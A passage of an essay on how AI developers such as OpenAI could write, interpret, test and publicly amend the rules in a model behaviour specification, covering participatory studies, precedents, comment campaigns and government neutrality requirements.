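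OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical. They were less willing to change rules that users can't override. According to the release notes, the project led to several improvements in the September 2025 version, including clearer language in the part of the Spec about seeking the truth.

OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Participants had also judged answers one prompt at a time. A person may reasonably prefer a persuasive political message in one conversation and still oppose a rule that lets a campaign generate a million of them. OpenAI's reviewers cited that kind of risk as a reason for caution, which is fair, but participants could have weighed it too if OpenAI had told them about it.

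### Letting participants judge the result

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how a model should answer three divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser in which situations. About 89% thought the final map of values was fair, even if their own value was not rated the wisest. However, they were approving a set of values, and people who accept the same values may still disagree about a rule's wording.

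In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. The group ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The same cycle of draft, criticism and revision could produce a behaviour rule for an AI model, although the statements in this study were about public policy.

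### One rule and several readings

Agreement on a rule's wording can also mislead, because people and models may understand the same words differently. OpenAI gives the example of a rule in its own Spec that a model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". How a model ranks answers depends on how it reads "generally". OpenAI's internal reviewers know what the company intended, but they can't check hundreds of thousands of rankings, so a model's interpretation usually replaces theirs.

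Jifan Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such problems in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated questions that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as being useful to a business and treating its customers fairly, and put them to 12 models from four developers. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 questions. On the questions where the answers of OpenAI's models differed most from one another, those models broke the Model Spec five to 13 times as often as usual.

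Models from different companies could disagree because they were trained differently. OpenAI trains all of its models on the same rules, so disagreement among them is a better sign that the rules are unclear or conflict with each other. The researchers also asked three models to judge whether answers complied with the Spec. The models' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, compared with 0.68 for the annotators who had to support their labels with sentences from Wikipedia. The tasks differ, but a clause in a specification seems to leave more room for interpretation than a factual sentence.

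Rewriting a rule can leave models less room to interpret it differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of models apply written principles to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. They tried revising a rule until the panel disagreed less about it, as a legislature might, and giving the panel instructions on how to interpret rules, as courts do. Both methods made the judgements significantly more consistent.

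A neutrality rule can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule. People would almost always agree on whether an answer followed the rule "Give each side exactly the same number of sentences", but that rule would require false balance on homeopathy. A developer that revised its rules only to reduce disagreement would tend to end up with rules about things that are easy to count.

### Worked cases as precedents

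A general rule also becomes clearer as people apply it to cases. OpenAI compares this to how court decisions fill in a written constitution. Its Model Spec includes short examples, each with a prompt, an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one, and the answers are often near the boundary between the two.

Examples are useful when they cover boundary cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 version is that in many of its new examples, several rules each lead to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a reader what to do when the rules conflict. An example in which a model refuses to invent election results would not help the raters who split six to four over voter identification.

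Two closer cases would help more. Suppose reviewers accepted an answer that gave three sentences to one side and one to the other, because the extra sentences reported research. They also judged an answer on lowering the voting age, with the same proportions, to be slanted because its extra sentences repeated one argument in different words. A rater who sees a third lopsided answer would know to check what the extra sentences add, which the word "slanted" alone wouldn't have told them.

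In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang asked people and language models to predict how particular communities would judge new cases. Those given similar past decisions generally came closer to the communities' own judgements than those given only written rules. The method copies a community's past judgements, including any slant in them.

Precedents can also change what a rule means without anyone amending its text. Wikipedia's editors reinterpreted their neutrality policy partly through a series of early disputes that one camp won. A developer that stores precedents should therefore record each one's date and reasons, publish the ones that shape political answers, and let people ask it to overturn old ones. Otherwise, whoever selects the cases can decide what "slanted" means without changing the published rule.

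### Amending the rule on slanted answers

Suppose the developer's current rule is "Do not give slanted answers about election law." After the six-to-four split, a rater proposes this replacement:

*Give arguments about facts space in proportion to the evidence for them. Give arguments about values roughly equal space.*

The table sets out how the proposal could become a rule. Developers have tried some of the steps, while others are conjecture.

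| Step | What would happen | Tried or conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The rater submits the wording with ten answers that divided the panel | Partly tried: OpenAI's staff can propose changes, and outsiders can send feedback |
| Evidence | Researchers collect the raters' reasons and check whether two meanings of "slanted" caused the split | Tried: OpenAI compared people's rankings and reasons with its Spec |
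| Open comment | Anyone may comment for 30 days, and a politically balanced sample then judges a revised draft | Wikipedia uses open comment, and Tessler and colleagues had groups criticise drafts; combining them for a model's rules is conjecture |
| Reasoned decision | Someone who did not draft the rule accepts or rejects it and answers the main objections in writing | Partly tried: OpenAI has explained some rejections; a decision-maker from outside the drafting team is conjecture |
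| Test on past cases | Models and people apply both wordings to old disputed answers | Partly tried: OpenAI tested draft wording against people's rankings; a test on appealed labels is conjecture |
| Scheduled review | The developer reopens the rule after six months, whether or not anyone complains | Conjecture |

Commenters would probably point out that the draft has a flaw, because many sentences combine a factual claim with a value judgment. For example, someone who fears that voter identification laws turn away eligible citizens, and thinks even a few such cases are too many, is making both. A commenter might suggest that raters first mark each sentence as mainly factual or mainly a value judgment, and the revised draft could include the voter identification answer as a worked example.

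The developer should test the new rule on answers that nobody used when writing it, because a rule designed around ten cases will do well on those ten. Suppose the developer sets aside 200 other disputed answers, and the new wording changes the verdict on 30 of them. A balanced panel then sees both verdicts for those 30, without knowing which rule produced which, and prefers the new one in 22 cases and the old one in eight. If the panel had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The developer should also check which side the changes favoured. If nearly all of them favoured supporters of identification laws, it should find out whether the old rule had been unfair to them or the new one is unfair to their opponents.

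At the scheduled review, the developer would read new appeals and check whether raters still disagree about the same kind of answer and whether models trained under the new rule write differently. OpenAI has published test prompts that cover every text-only part of the Spec, but it admits they are few for such a broad document, so testing a single rule would require its own larger set. Without a fixed review date, the developer would mainly reopen the rules that attract loud complaints.

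### Legal responsibility and safety

A developer may reply that it can't hand control of its rules to the public, because it is responsible for what its models do. One stated goal of the October 2025 Spec was to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). The Wikimedia Foundation can leave everyday decisions to editors partly because US law generally shields websites from liability for what their users write. A developer can be much less sure of protection for text that its own model writes.

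That is a good reason for the developer to keep a veto, but it doesn't justify using the veto without explanation. The developer could accept the outcome of an open process by default and publish its reasons whenever it refuses. Readers could then see whether it had a legal objection or feared bad publicity. Fear of bad publicity is a weaker reason for rejecting a rule about political balance, because even a fair answer may embarrass a company.

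Safety rules are harder to open to amendment. A vote should never be able to let a model help build a biological weapon, and a detailed public debate about where that rule stops could help people get around it. OpenAI could limit this problem by using the levels it assigns to its rules. It could open its objectivity rule to amendment, since that rule is a default that users can override, and keep the hard safety limits closed.

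Somebody still has to decide which rules are safety rules. OpenAI's decision to let users override the rule on side effects shows that a company can reclassify a rule in an ordinary update. A developer could also label a political rule a safety rule and so close it to amendment. This would be harder to do unnoticed if developers published a reason for each reclassification and let people contest a rule's classification even when they can't amend the rule.

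### Organised campaigns and global users

Open comment periods attract organised groups. In 2017, the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Language models have since made it much easier to write a million comments that all look different.

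The damage a comment campaign can do depends on how the developer uses the comments. If the developer counts them, a campaign can win by volume, but if it uses them only to find arguments and evidence, repeated copies of an argument add nothing. The developer can then invite a balanced sample of people to judge what the comments raise. People can't volunteer for the sample, though a campaign may still influence it by crowding out other arguments in the comments it reads.

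Multiplying the groups' agreement gives less protection against coordinated voting than it seems to. If 10,000 coordinated accounts join the larger of two groups, they barely affect the score of a statement that the group already supports. But if they all vote against popular statements, the software may sort them into a third group, whose low agreement would lower the score of every statement they oppose. To prevent this, the developer would have to verify that each participant is a real, separate person, which means collecting personal information.

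Even honest participation leaves out most users. About a third of the people in OpenAI's study lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. A percentage based on 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the study can't establish what Kenyans or Chileans in general want.

Even with a larger global sample, Europeans could easily outvote Americans on an answer about voter ID in American elections. Voters in many European countries routinely show a national identity card and may find it odd that Americans argue about this. For a question about one country's law, the developer could recruit supporters and opponents from that country and label the resulting precedents as specific to it. For questions that cross borders, such as a war, no country's panel is an obvious choice, and the developer would have to publish how it chose.

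OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. Local defaults could reflect differences in law and custom, but they could also let a national majority define neutrality in a way that minorities find unfair. Any local panel would therefore need members from those minorities.

### Governments' definitions of neutrality

Governments may set rules before such panels do. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological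 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order covers what the government buys and does not regulate what developers offer the public. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies largely on disclosure, such as documents describing the model and a way for users to report bad answers. A contractor that breaks the principles and doesn't correct the problem may lose the contract and have to pay for taking its model out of service.

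Supporters of the order can point to real failures, such as its example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, when users asked for pictures of them. People of any party can see that this was inaccurate. But the order names only one side's ideas as an example of dogma, so its definition of neutrality isn't neutral. It also includes no measure of slant, so an official who dislikes the sentence saying voter impersonation is rare could call it partisan, while the developer could defend it as truth-seeking.

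The order allows a developer to build in a political judgement if users ask for it or can readily see it, and a developer can show compliance partly by disclosing its specification. This gives companies a reason to publish their rules. The order may also encourage them to adopt the government's preferred wording for all users, because maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two.

Other governments have different demands. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". No single rule on political topics could satisfy both governments while giving views their due weight.

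An open amendment procedure can keep legal commands separate from findings about fairness, though it can't protect a developer from the law. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI committed to tell ChatGPT's users when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws, and Mowshowitz found the principles that include this promise unchanged a year later. A developer could likewise mark, for each rule, which clauses a government required, in which country and since when. The voter identification rule might then have one wording kept after comment and testing and another that applies only to federal contracts, and anyone could compare the two.
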